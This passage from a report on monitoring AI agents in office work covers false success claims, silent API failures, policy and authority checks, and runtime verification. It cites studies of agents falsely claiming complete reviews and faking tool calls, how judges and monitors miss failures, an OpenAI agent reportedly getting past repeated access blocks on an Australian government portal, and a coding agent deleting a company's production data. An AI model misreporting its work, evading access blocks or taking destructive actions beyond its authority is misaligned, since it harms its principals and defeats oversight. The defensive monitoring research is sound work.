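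The more dramatic AppWorld results don't measure how well a monitor can tell a false claim of success from a true one, because the test set contained only failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The judges scored at most 0.54, and a classifier that reads only the sequence of commands the agent sent scored 0.95. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The classifier learned only to separate false successes from honest failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field in which the agent declares success or failure.

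None of the five judges was among the strongest models by late 2026, so a stronger model might do better. Newer tests suggest that the evidence a judge is given matters at least as much. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs of agents operating phones, about half of them successful, and compared six judging methods across five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the best methods relied on screenshots taken during the run, which give a judge evidence beyond the agent's own account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so poorly in Advani's test, was right in 78% to 87% of cases in this one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because accuracy and AUROC are different measures and Wang and colleagues included failures of every kind, some of which were probably easier to spot than a confident false claim.

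A screenshot is not always enough to confirm that work was completed. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a single screenshot, it did no better than chance. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language-model judge and a program that read the application's exact state used the same checklist to assess 120 computer tasks. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 95 tasks, and the program agreed with them on 113. Some runs looked right on the screen but had left the application in a slightly wrong state.

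*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) describes existing judges as unreliable on long runs. An example in *AgentHorizon* (2026) shows why. An agent asked to design a logo containing a triangle got the shape wrong but recoloured and exported the image as instructed, so the run looks successful unless somebody checks the shape. Both projects favour judges that can search the record for particular evidence instead of reading it through once. Such a judge can also fail. Wu added a language model to review the previous day's output of the personal-assistant system, and it found real faults, including a fabrication. It also had two bugs, one of which made it report that a text had been cut short when it had not.

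### Failures that begin in a tool

In the cases so far, the agent could have found evidence of its failure, but sometimes the evidence itself is wrong. Agents get most of their information through APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another. If an API ignores part of a request, it may still return a success code and a well-formed response that doesn't match what the agent requested.

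Suppose the invented agent queries the accounting system for the number of unpaid invoices a supplier has. The supplier has 400 invoices, of which 12 are unpaid. The agent's instructions give the name of the "unpaid" filter slightly wrong, so the system ignores the unrecognised filter and returns 400, which the agent reports as the number of unpaid invoices. Its trace shows a successful request and an accurate copy of the reply, so comparing the report with the trace would not reveal the error.

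Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs, such as databases of genes and scientific papers, for silent failures. They sent each API a few requests containing plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Some returned fewer records than requested without warning, and three dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. Overall, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The researchers chose the mistakes, so the results show that the fault is widespread but not how often agents run into it.

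Dip and colleagues tested what agents do with such answers by building a catalogue of 400 records and planting faults in its API. They asked seven openly available models to count the records that met two or three conditions. With no protection, the models gave a wrong number in 74.0% of the runs with a fault.

Arithmetic can detect the fault, because the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. In the invoice example, a working filter gives 12 + 388 = 400. If the system ignores the filter, both counts come back as 400 and add up to 800. Dip and colleagues had the software that runs the agent's tools send the extra queries for this check itself.

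Detecting the fault was easier than getting the agent to act on it. When a judge saw the results of the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault (and 13.9% of those without one). The agent received the judge's verdict but still repeated the flagged figure in 77.4% of the flagged runs. When the software attached a plain warning to the result, agents repeated the figure in 64.4% of the warned runs. The warning did affect their answers, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

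The agents gave wrong answers partly because they assumed they had to give a number. With the warning alone, 70.1% of answers were wrong. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", this fell to an average of 18.2%, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With a general instruction to be careful, but without the evidence from the extra queries, 73.3% were wrong. When the software withheld any figure that failed the check, so that the agent had nothing to repeat, only 1.7% were wrong.

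Stronger models also gave wrong counts. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 89.4% of the runs with a fault. The warning and the permission together cut this to 2.3%, but two other versions of GPT-5.6 were still wrong 36% and 45% of the time. Dip and colleagues ran these models on a company platform and cannot release the logs, so nobody else can recount the results.

Withholding a figure prevents a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. Correct answers in the faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly replied that the count could not be determined. The check also works best on the faults its designers had in mind. On six new kinds of fault, written after the design was finished, 24.5% of answers were still wrong. In a separate test, the researchers altered one filter name in the documentation of nine real APIs. There, a much simpler rule that rejected any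 request using a filter missing from the API's published list did as well as the full method.

### How an error message became an industry analysis

A language model can also turn a fault into something that reads like finished work. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a nightly job used a model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then to look for themes across them. One night a malformed character in a note broke a request, and the server returned an error message. The job's logging function wrote its diagnostics to the same channel that the next step read as data, so the job stored the error messages as if they were extracted signals.

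The second stage then received a collection of error codes and instructions to find patterns in them. It produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single redirection in the code that sent diagnostics to a separate error channel. Wu also cleaned up the malformed characters and added instructions not to invent things, but regards such instructions as the last line of defence, because the model had done what models normally do with the text they receive.

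The digest had arrived on time and in the usual form, so a check for missing outputs would have passed it. A weekly review in the same system failed in a similar way, though no model invented anything. When the call to the model failed, a fallback program sent out leftover headings instead of a review. The status file still recorded that the model had worked, because the code wrote that line whether or not the call succeeded. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

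### Checking the claim against the record

The remedy in all these cases is to check evidence other than the agent's own report. In the invented company, the reconciliation program could do this by starting from the payments in the agent's summary instead of the invoices due. It should also check that the money went to the payee's bank account, because it would otherwise count a payment to a fraudster as confirmation of the claim. Until the bank updates its ledger, the program should show the claim as unconfirmed. At 480 payments a day, this costs the company almost nothing, whereas with Advani's classifier people would have to sort through flagged runs, half of which were sound. Advani recommends using the classifier to decide what people should look at first, and checking the record directly where mistakes are serious.

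When an agent claims to have finished is also a good time to check its work. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that monitors runs for signs of struggle, such as repeated actions, but it missed failures in which the agent quickly and smoothly reached a wrong result. They conclude that these failures need a separate check when the agent makes its claim.

Checking the ledger can go wrong in the same way as the agent's own queries. If the monitor misnames a filter in its search, it may receive every payment to the supplier and mistake one of them for a match. The company can test for this by occasionally searching for a payment that it knows does not exist. The check also shows only whether the agent did what it claimed. If the agent breaks policy by paying an invoice that has no delivery receipt, the ledger will still show the payment.

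### Work without a system of record

For much office work, no database contains the correct answer. For example, an agent might advise a manager that a contract is safe to sign, or report that it has reviewed a set of documents and found no problems. The trace can still show whether the agent did the work its answer is supposed to be based on.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents falsely claim to have reviewed every file they were given. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, five jobs such as auditing the code of a billing service. They then checked the trace of each run, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line of it. The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed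 a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the rest, about one in five, it admitted the gap. The researchers chose demanding jobs because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in easier work.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files to measure the quality of the reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects. Agents that had opened every file still missed 32%, and some of them had read less than half of the lines. A false claim of completeness was therefore a useful warning of a poor review, although a true claim did not guarantee a good one.

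Where the trace is the only evidence, the agent must also be unable to alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools, not the agent, should therefore write the trace.

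A company could use both methods on advice. It could check whether the agent opened the contract and the relevant policy before answering, and it could occasionally give the agent a contract with a known flaw to see whether the agent finds it. The company could use the results from these planted contracts to estimate how often the agent's advice is wrong. To know whether the advice on a particular contract is right, the manager would still need somebody to read that contract.

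## Policy violations

An agent violates policy when it breaks a rule that the organisation has adopted or is bound by, such as one in a company handbook, a contract or a law. The agent can do this and still pay the right supplier the right amount on time, so reconciling payments with invoices does not expose the violation.

### Three types of rule

A prohibition rules out an act, an obligation with a deadline requires an act by a certain time, and a rule about order allows one act only after another has happened. The table shows what a monitor has to record to check each type of rule.

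| Type of rule | Invented example | What the monitor must record | When a violation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never pay a supplier on a sanctions list | Every payment, the identity of the payee, and the list as it stood that day | When the payment goes out |
| Obligation with a deadline | Answer a supplier's complaint within two working days | The complaint, the reply, the time of each, and which complaint the reply answers | When two working days have passed without a reply |
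| Rule about order | Confirm new bank details by telephone before paying | The call and the payment, their order, and the account number that each concerned | When the payment goes out with no earlier call |

Some policy violations are omissions, such as failing to answer a complaint or confirm an account. A missing entry in the call log shows that nobody called only if every call is logged. The monitor also needs the version of the rule that was in force at the time. Otherwise, after a handbook change in June, it could wrongly flag payments that followed the rules in May.

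Even a record that a check took place may not show that it was done correctly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, though its decisions did not take effect. The agent missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A monitor that only looked for a screening step before each approval would have missed the error, because the step was always there. To catch it, the monitor would have needed both the name the agent searched for and the name on the application.

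### Why single steps are not enough

Suppose an AI agent opens an email in which a supplier gives new bank details. It updates the supplier's record and pays a $6,000 invoice to the new account. The company allows the agent to take each of these steps, so a monitor that examines one step at a time finds nothing wrong. But nobody telephoned the supplier to confirm the change, and if the email came from a fraudster, the money is probably gone.

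The payment instruction would have been identical in every field if someone had made the call that morning, as policy required, so only the earlier part of the trace shows the violation.

Tuan and Sanyal define a run as compliant if, at every step, the agent's action is permitted, its subject is within scope and all the rules hold. However, one of their sample rules, "always verify identity before account access", concerns the order of steps. Checking this rule step by step works well, but only if the monitor keeps a record of past verifications and consults it at each step.

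### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, build this memory into the definition of a policy. They treat each policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, the steps the agent has completed so far on this task. The proposed next action is s\*. Σ is the state of the organisation, which covers relevant facts outside this agent's path, such as what other agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

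For the telephone rule, the function would return 1 if the agent proposes to pay an account it learned about from an email and neither P nor Σ contains a confirming call. Otherwise it would return 0. The function would need to check Σ because a different agent, or a clerk, may have made the call.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight sample policies, six of which return only 0 or 1. One of the other two concerns leaks. If the agent is about to send something outside the organisation, the score is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read, divided by the scale's top level. An agent that has read level 3 data on a five-level scale would score 0.6. Reading the data or sending an email is harmless on its own, but sending an email after reading the data may leak it.

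When several policies apply to an action, the framework combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the chance that the action violates at least one of them. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so an organisation could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula assumes that the policies are independent, so 40% overstates the risk if all ten scores reflect the same suspicious fact.

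Access control, which determines the kinds of action an agent's credentials allow, is a special case of this function. It typically depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, not on the path, the details of the action or the state of the organisation. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. This stops forbidden types of action, but the agent in the invented example needs permission both to update suppliers and to pay them, and those two permissions let it violate the telephone rule.

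Prompting means putting the rule in the agent's instructions, for example "always telephone before paying a new account". This probably makes violations rarer, but it does not enforce the rule, because an instruction does not evaluate the proposed payment and cannot stop it. The paper calls prompting a special case of the framework too in its abstract, but argues in the main text that it is "not a case at all". The main text is right by the paper's own definition, since an instruction returns no score.

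An organisation can check for policy violations before each action or afterwards. Checking beforehand lets it block a payment that breaks policy, but only if every action must pass through the check. An agent that can write and run its own code may find a way around it. A company that rents an agent from a supplier who provides logs but no way to intervene can only check afterwards.

The framework is a useful way to think about policies, but Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, so the paper does not show how many violations such a system would catch. Two of the three authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing this kind of software. The scores in Kyvvu's own system are severity ratings, because the company does not yet have the data to turn them into probabilities. The paper also says that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review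 reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Three verdicts on a growing trace

Runtime verification, the field that Bollig's lecture notes introduce, provides an exact method for checking rules about order. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) start from rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what happens before, after or until something else. One of their examples, ¬p U init ("not p until init"), means that nothing bad (p) may happen before a program has run its start-up routine (init).

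The telephone rule has the same form, ¬pay U call, where "pay" is a payment to the new account and "call" is a telephone call in which the supplier confirms it. After each step, the monitor checks the rule against every possible continuation of the trace. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the rule and "satisfied" if every continuation would. Otherwise the rule is undecided.

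The table runs the rule through two traces made up of the same five steps, with the last two in a different order.

| Step | Agent pays first | Verdict | Agent calls first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email with the new bank details | Undecided | Reads the email with the new bank details | Undecided |
| 2 | Matches the invoice with its order and receipt | Undecided | Matches the invoice with its order and receipt | Undecided |
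| 3 | Updates the supplier's record | Undecided | Updates the supplier's record | Undecided |
| 4 | Pays $6,000 to the new account | Violated | Calls the supplier, who confirms the account | Satisfied |
| 5 | Calls the supplier, who confirms the account | Violated | Pays $6,000 to the new account | Satisfied |

If the agent pays first, calling afterwards does not change the verdict, though it may reassure the finance manager. If it calls first, the monitor can stop tracking these bank details after step 4. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because after step 3 it would have to report the rule as either kept or broken, even though the agent could still keep or break it.

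Their method turns a formula into the smallest possible machine that gives these verdicts, and the machine reports a violation at the first step where one is certain. The machine for the telephone rule needs three states, one for each verdict. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a standard collection of practical rules, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. A company could therefore run thousands of such monitors at little cost.

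It would need a separate copy for each change of bank details. A single rule covering all future changes could never be satisfied while the agent was still working, since the next change might break it. Strictly, ¬pay U call also requires the call to happen eventually, which makes no sense if the company drops the supplier. Logicians have a weaker "until" without this requirement, but the monitor gives the same verdicts for both on any finite trace.

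Two rules can be violated together from the start even when each is still undecided on its own. Suppose one manager requires the agent to pay invoice 2217 at some point and another forbids it ever to pay that invoice. The agent could still satisfy either rule, but not both. A company should therefore check its rules against one another before giving them to a monitor. Bauer and colleagues claimed that nobody could define the three verdicts by building them up from the parts of a formula. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) disputes this and offers such a definition.

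If the company does not log telephone calls, the monitor will report a violation in both columns of the table as soon as the payment goes out. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) handles such gaps with six verdicts instead of three, including one for cases where the visible part of the trace can never show whether the rule was followed. That would be the correct verdict on every payment to a new account if the company has no call log.

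### From written rules to a working monitor

Few organisations write their rules in temporal logic. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts from rules in ordinary English. The paper applies it to skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that give an agent an ability such as editing spreadsheets. A skill often comes with rules, such as a requirement to ask before deleting anything, but normally nothing enforces them.

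VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into a uniform list of events, each with an action, named details such as a file or an account, a status (success or error) and part of the output. A language model then translates the English rules into a small formal language, using only actions and details that appear in the run. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks the rules against the events. If they conflict, VIGIL identifies the event responsible and can block it before it takes effect.

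The formal language can express rules that forbid an act, require another act before it, or require another act after it, optionally within a set number of events. A rule can also require two events to share a value. Under the telephone rule, for example, every payment to account x would need an earlier call that confirmed account x, and a call about a different account would not count.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of real agents, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with two existing systems, AgentSpec and Progent, which check each action as the agent proposes it, and with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that judged each run from its full record.

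| System | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 sound runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 | 90.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46.0% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 73.9% |

VIGIL's recall was therefore 95.8%, against 66.7% for the judge. Its advantage came from rules that depend on earlier steps. On AgentDojo, a public test in which most violations are visible in a single action, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms and the judge caught 297 with 34. VIGIL also relied on the details of each event, such as file names in commands. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts these details, recall on the 152 runs fell to 63.9%.

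The remaining errors show where the method is weak. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that archived a file and deleted the original without the integrity check the rules required in between. Both acts took place inside the script, so neither appeared in the trace. In one false alarm, the English rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. A person who read the translated rule could have spotted this mistake before the monitor ran.

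These results probably overstate the system's performance. Li and colleagues screened part of the collection for runs whose documentation stated an enforceable rule, so vague rules were unlikely to be included. They also labelled the runs themselves. Nearly half of the runs contained a violation, and where violations are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

In a second study, the researchers tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used skills published by companies and open-source projects. They replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged each command, so the runs could do no real harm. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them (77%). They do not say how many violations it missed. In one confirmed case, a skill from the data company Databricks required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check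 did not give the required result, but the agent carried on. In another, an agent overwrote an existing file, which a Microsoft skill prohibited.

Some of the 34 are better described as gaps in the rules than as violations. One set of NVIDIA skills put no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. The alarm was still useful, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

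### Violations in successful runs

Tests of agents usually check only whether the task ended in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a corrupt success if it passes such a test but the agent broke the required procedure. Advani distinguishes this from false success, in which the task itself fails.

Cao and colleagues tested three models on tau-bench, an earlier version of the simulated customer-service test that Advani used. GPT-5 judged the runs using the written policy, the correct answer to the task and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent acted according to the policy, made only true statements about the policy, did what it told the customer it was doing, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A run had to pass all six checks to still count as a success.

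| Model | Retail: success as scored | Retail: success with no violation | Airline: success as scored | Airline: success with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, meaning they involved a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. Counting violations also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks only when violations were ignored. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

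The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes flagged by the judge on the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. They did not do the same for the runs that the judge passed, so its recall is unknown.

However, the range of 27% to 78% overestimates policy violations in the ordinary sense. On the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up only 35% of GPT-5's errors, 30% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's. Many of the other errors were false statements about the rules or the customer's data. A company may well forbid its agents to misinform customers, but leaving a question unanswered is often just poor service. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may follow procedures better.

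Many violations are also minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had earned a perfect score on tau2-bench. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator tool that the rules required. One such sum, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct. The rule is sensible because language models sometimes get sums wrong, but a finance manager would want this alarm to look different from one about an unconfirmed bank account. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk.

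### Five agents and one customer

Several agents can violate a policy together even when each one stays within its limit. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, which proposes five tests for a company's controls, describes a case in which a company allows only one contact per customer per day. Its five agents, each responsible for a different product line, each keep to one message a day, but all five write to the same customer on the same day. Forrester considers such cases unsolved by current products, though this is an analyst's opinion and not a trial result.

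Whether anyone violated the policy depends on whom it applies to. If it limits what the company may send to a customer, the company broke it with the second message, even though every agent kept to its own limit. If it limits only what each agent may send, nobody broke it, and the company should change the policy if it dislikes the result. Forrester's wording describes a limit on company outreach, so this was a violation.

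A monitor that counts outgoing messages by customer and date will easily find this violation, which monitoring each agent separately will never reveal. The count can be made without using any information about the agents' reasoning. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, it belongs in Σ, the state of the organisation.

Preventing the violation is harder than detecting it. If all five agents check the shared count at 9:00, each finds no messages and sends one. The company can avoid this by making each agent reserve the day's only contact before messaging a customer, in a database that accepts one reservation per customer per day. Kyvvu's system does not update its shared state everywhere at once, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that it may miss violations when many agents act at the same time. The alarm should also go to someone responsible for all outreach, because the manager of one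 product line cannot stop the other four.

A monitor can check a numeric limit by counting, but other rules require it to track who has what information. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents have permission for everything they do, but the delegation may have passed confidential information to the trading agent. To detect this, the monitor has to label the data and record which agents have received it.

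One agent can create the same problem over time. In another of Forrester's cases, an agent looks up 200 customer records one by one, each with permission, and compiles them into a database that nobody in the company is allowed to export. An agent could similarly split one large payment into several small ones to stay under a limit.

All these solutions assume that one organisation can see every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this singular governance and contrasts it with systems in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. If an outside marketing agency runs one of the five agents, the company can count that agent's messages only if the agency agrees to report them.

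### Vague rules

The rules "be professional" and "escalate special cases" are too vague to write as formulas, but for different reasons. The monitor can read every message the agent sent, so the trace contains the evidence for judging professionalism, but people could still disagree about whether anything milder than an insult, such as a curt reply, breaks the rule. For special cases, the organisation has not defined "special", and the trace may not include the fact that makes a case special.

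Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that written rules usually describe the normal case and leave out the exceptions that experienced staff know. In one of their examples, a rule to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution can make matters worse if the customer only wants to know the amount of a refund. They suggest comparing a case where the rule worked with a similar one where it failed and looking for the fact that differed. Here, the difference is whether the customer wanted sympathy or a remedy, which becomes a question somebody has to answer before acting.

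The method turns "complex cases go to a human" into an instruction to escalate whenever the agent cannot reliably tell what kind of help the customer needs. In the invented company, the finance staff might find that they mostly use "special" to mean suppliers the company is in dispute with. The monitor could then check each payment against a list of disputes. Li and Zhao have not tested the method, and they warn that it relies on staff being frank about past failures, which they may not be if the record could count against them.

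Some rules, such as a ban on unprofessional language, will stay vague, because an agent could avoid everything on a list of banned phrases and still be rude. Employers give human staff broad standards partly because exact rules cannot cover unforeseen situations. A language model can apply a broad standard to new messages, and it can read all of them when a manager could only sample them. With good guidance, it can also be accurate. Cao and colleagues agreed with 89.3% of a random sample of 150 GPT-5 assessments.

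But that judge had a detailed written policy and the correct answer to each task, and a judge of professionalism would have neither. In the same study, all three models received a perfect score for tone, which may mean that the agents were always polite or that the judge was too lenient. Even with written rules, the judge in the VIGIL study missed a third of the violations.

Another objection, from Kaptein and colleagues, is that a language model judge may give different verdicts on the same trace, so an auditor cannot reproduce the decision. They therefore require policies to be deterministic and would treat a call to a judge as one more step in the path. The organisation can log and review that step, but the logged verdict may still be wrong.

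The hardest objection to answer is that the company may never have settled what "professional" means. The judge then has to apply its own definition, and its verdicts become a policy that nobody in the company adopted. The company can measure the problem by having two managers independently label the same 100 messages. If they disagree about 20, no judge can agree with both of them on more than 80, and the disputed messages have no correct label from which to calculate recall.

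A language-model judge is still useful for clear cases, such as insults and threats. For borderline messages, it should return "undecided" and pass them to a person. Unlike the undecided verdicts of Bauer and colleagues, these will not resolve as the trace grows, so a person has to decide. The company can keep those decisions as examples for the judge, and if the same question keeps coming up, it can write an exact rule, such as "never threaten a supplier with legal action".

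## Authority breaches

A policy usually applies to everyone who does a certain kind of work, but a grant of authority applies to one agent. The same $14,000 payment can be proper when the finance manager makes it and a breach when the AI agent does, so a monitor has to identify who acted and check what authority their principal had granted them.

### Ability, permission and authority

An agent's ability is what it could do with its skills and tools if it tried. Its permissions are what the software lets it do with its credentials. Either can differ from its authority, which depends on what its principal has granted.

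In the invented company, the unapproved payment of $14,000 is within the invoice agent's permissions but outside its authority. The agent can also write code, so it might be able to get into the payroll database, although it has neither a login for it nor the authority to use it. An agent can also have the authority to do something its permissions don't allow. If the bank accepts no more than $50,000 from the agent's login and the finance manager approves a payment of $60,000, the agent has the authority to make the payment, but the bank will refuse it. This may lead to a missing output, but it isn't an authority breach.

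Access software mostly deals with permissions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and looked at the cloud access systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In these systems, an agent's credentials don't show which user's task justifies a call. In the invented company, the bank login works equally well for a real invoice and a forged one.

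### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the Australian agency that runs the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the incident to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It had tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body before it turned to the Medicare portal.

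OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks. OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing old runs and reported it in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October and called the breaches of Australian government sites accidental, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

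Here the agent's ability went beyond its permissions, since it had no account that gave access to those files. It also went beyond its authority, because a request to research public spending doesn't include reading a government's internal files. OpenAI could not have granted that authority, because the files belonged to the Australian government and a principal can only grant powers that it is entitled to give. For a monitor, a refusal from somebody else's server therefore marks a limit on the agent's authority, whatever the agent's instructions contain.

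In the second incident, described in Brinsa's (2026) *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The account is second-hand and comes from a consultancy's website. In late April, the agent, a Cursor product running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. Its credentials did not work properly, and while looking for a fix it opened a file that had nothing to do with the task. The file contained an access token for PocketOS's cloud account, and with that token the agent deleted a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be lost with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

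PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the principles it had violated. The cloud provider's software still worked as designed, because the token was valid and permitted the deletion of the volume. But the deletion was far outside the agent's authority, which covered work on a test system. A monitor that looked only for refused or invalid requests would have missed it.

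### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of US law on acting on another's behalf, distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way, based on what the principal has communicated to it. An agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a set of teaching notes, draws the same distinction between the agent's reasonable belief and the third party's.

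Suppose the invented company writes to its suppliers that its AI agent "handles all payment matters". The agent then promises a supplier $14,000 by Friday without asking the finance manager. The promise is a breach because the agent has no actual authority to make it. But the company may have to keep the promise, because the supplier read the letter and couldn't have known about the $10,000 limit. If the company had never written to the supplier and the agent had simply claimed full powers, the supplier would have a weak case. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, apparent agency can never arise solely from what the supposed agent does.

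An authority breach can therefore bind the company, so it should be detected before the other side relies on it. Withdrawing an agent's authority may not stop it from binding the company. Under the Restatement, apparent authority can outlast actual authority and ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the invented company takes the agent off payments to a supplier, it should tell the supplier as well as change the agent's settings.

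Actual authority also covers steps that the principal clearly implied but did not state. Open Casebook gives the example of a person asked to repair a car's brakes. The person may choose the size of socket wrench without being told, but may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Whether they may order brake parts is less clear. The same problem arises constantly with AI agents because they choose their own steps. An invoice agent has implied authority to look up a purchase order, but probably not to order replacement goods when a delivery receipt is missing.

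These legal ideas fit AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that it is uncertain how established doctrines will apply to autonomous systems. They cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given, and lost because the chatbot was part of its service. A company may therefore be held liable for its software without anyone deciding whether the software was an agent.

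A monitor also can't fully apply the legal test for actual authority, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's beliefs. But it can compare the agent's act with what the principal communicated and assess whether a reasonable reader would have understood the act to be included. This assessment relies on documents, so the company can make it easier by putting the grant of authority in writing.

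### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse real authority by using it for the wrong person. This is usually called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler also collected statistics, and Tymshare let it write files in its own directory so that it could save them.

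Customers could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The customer didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It was supposed to use the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability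 for the output file, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file could not have given it one.

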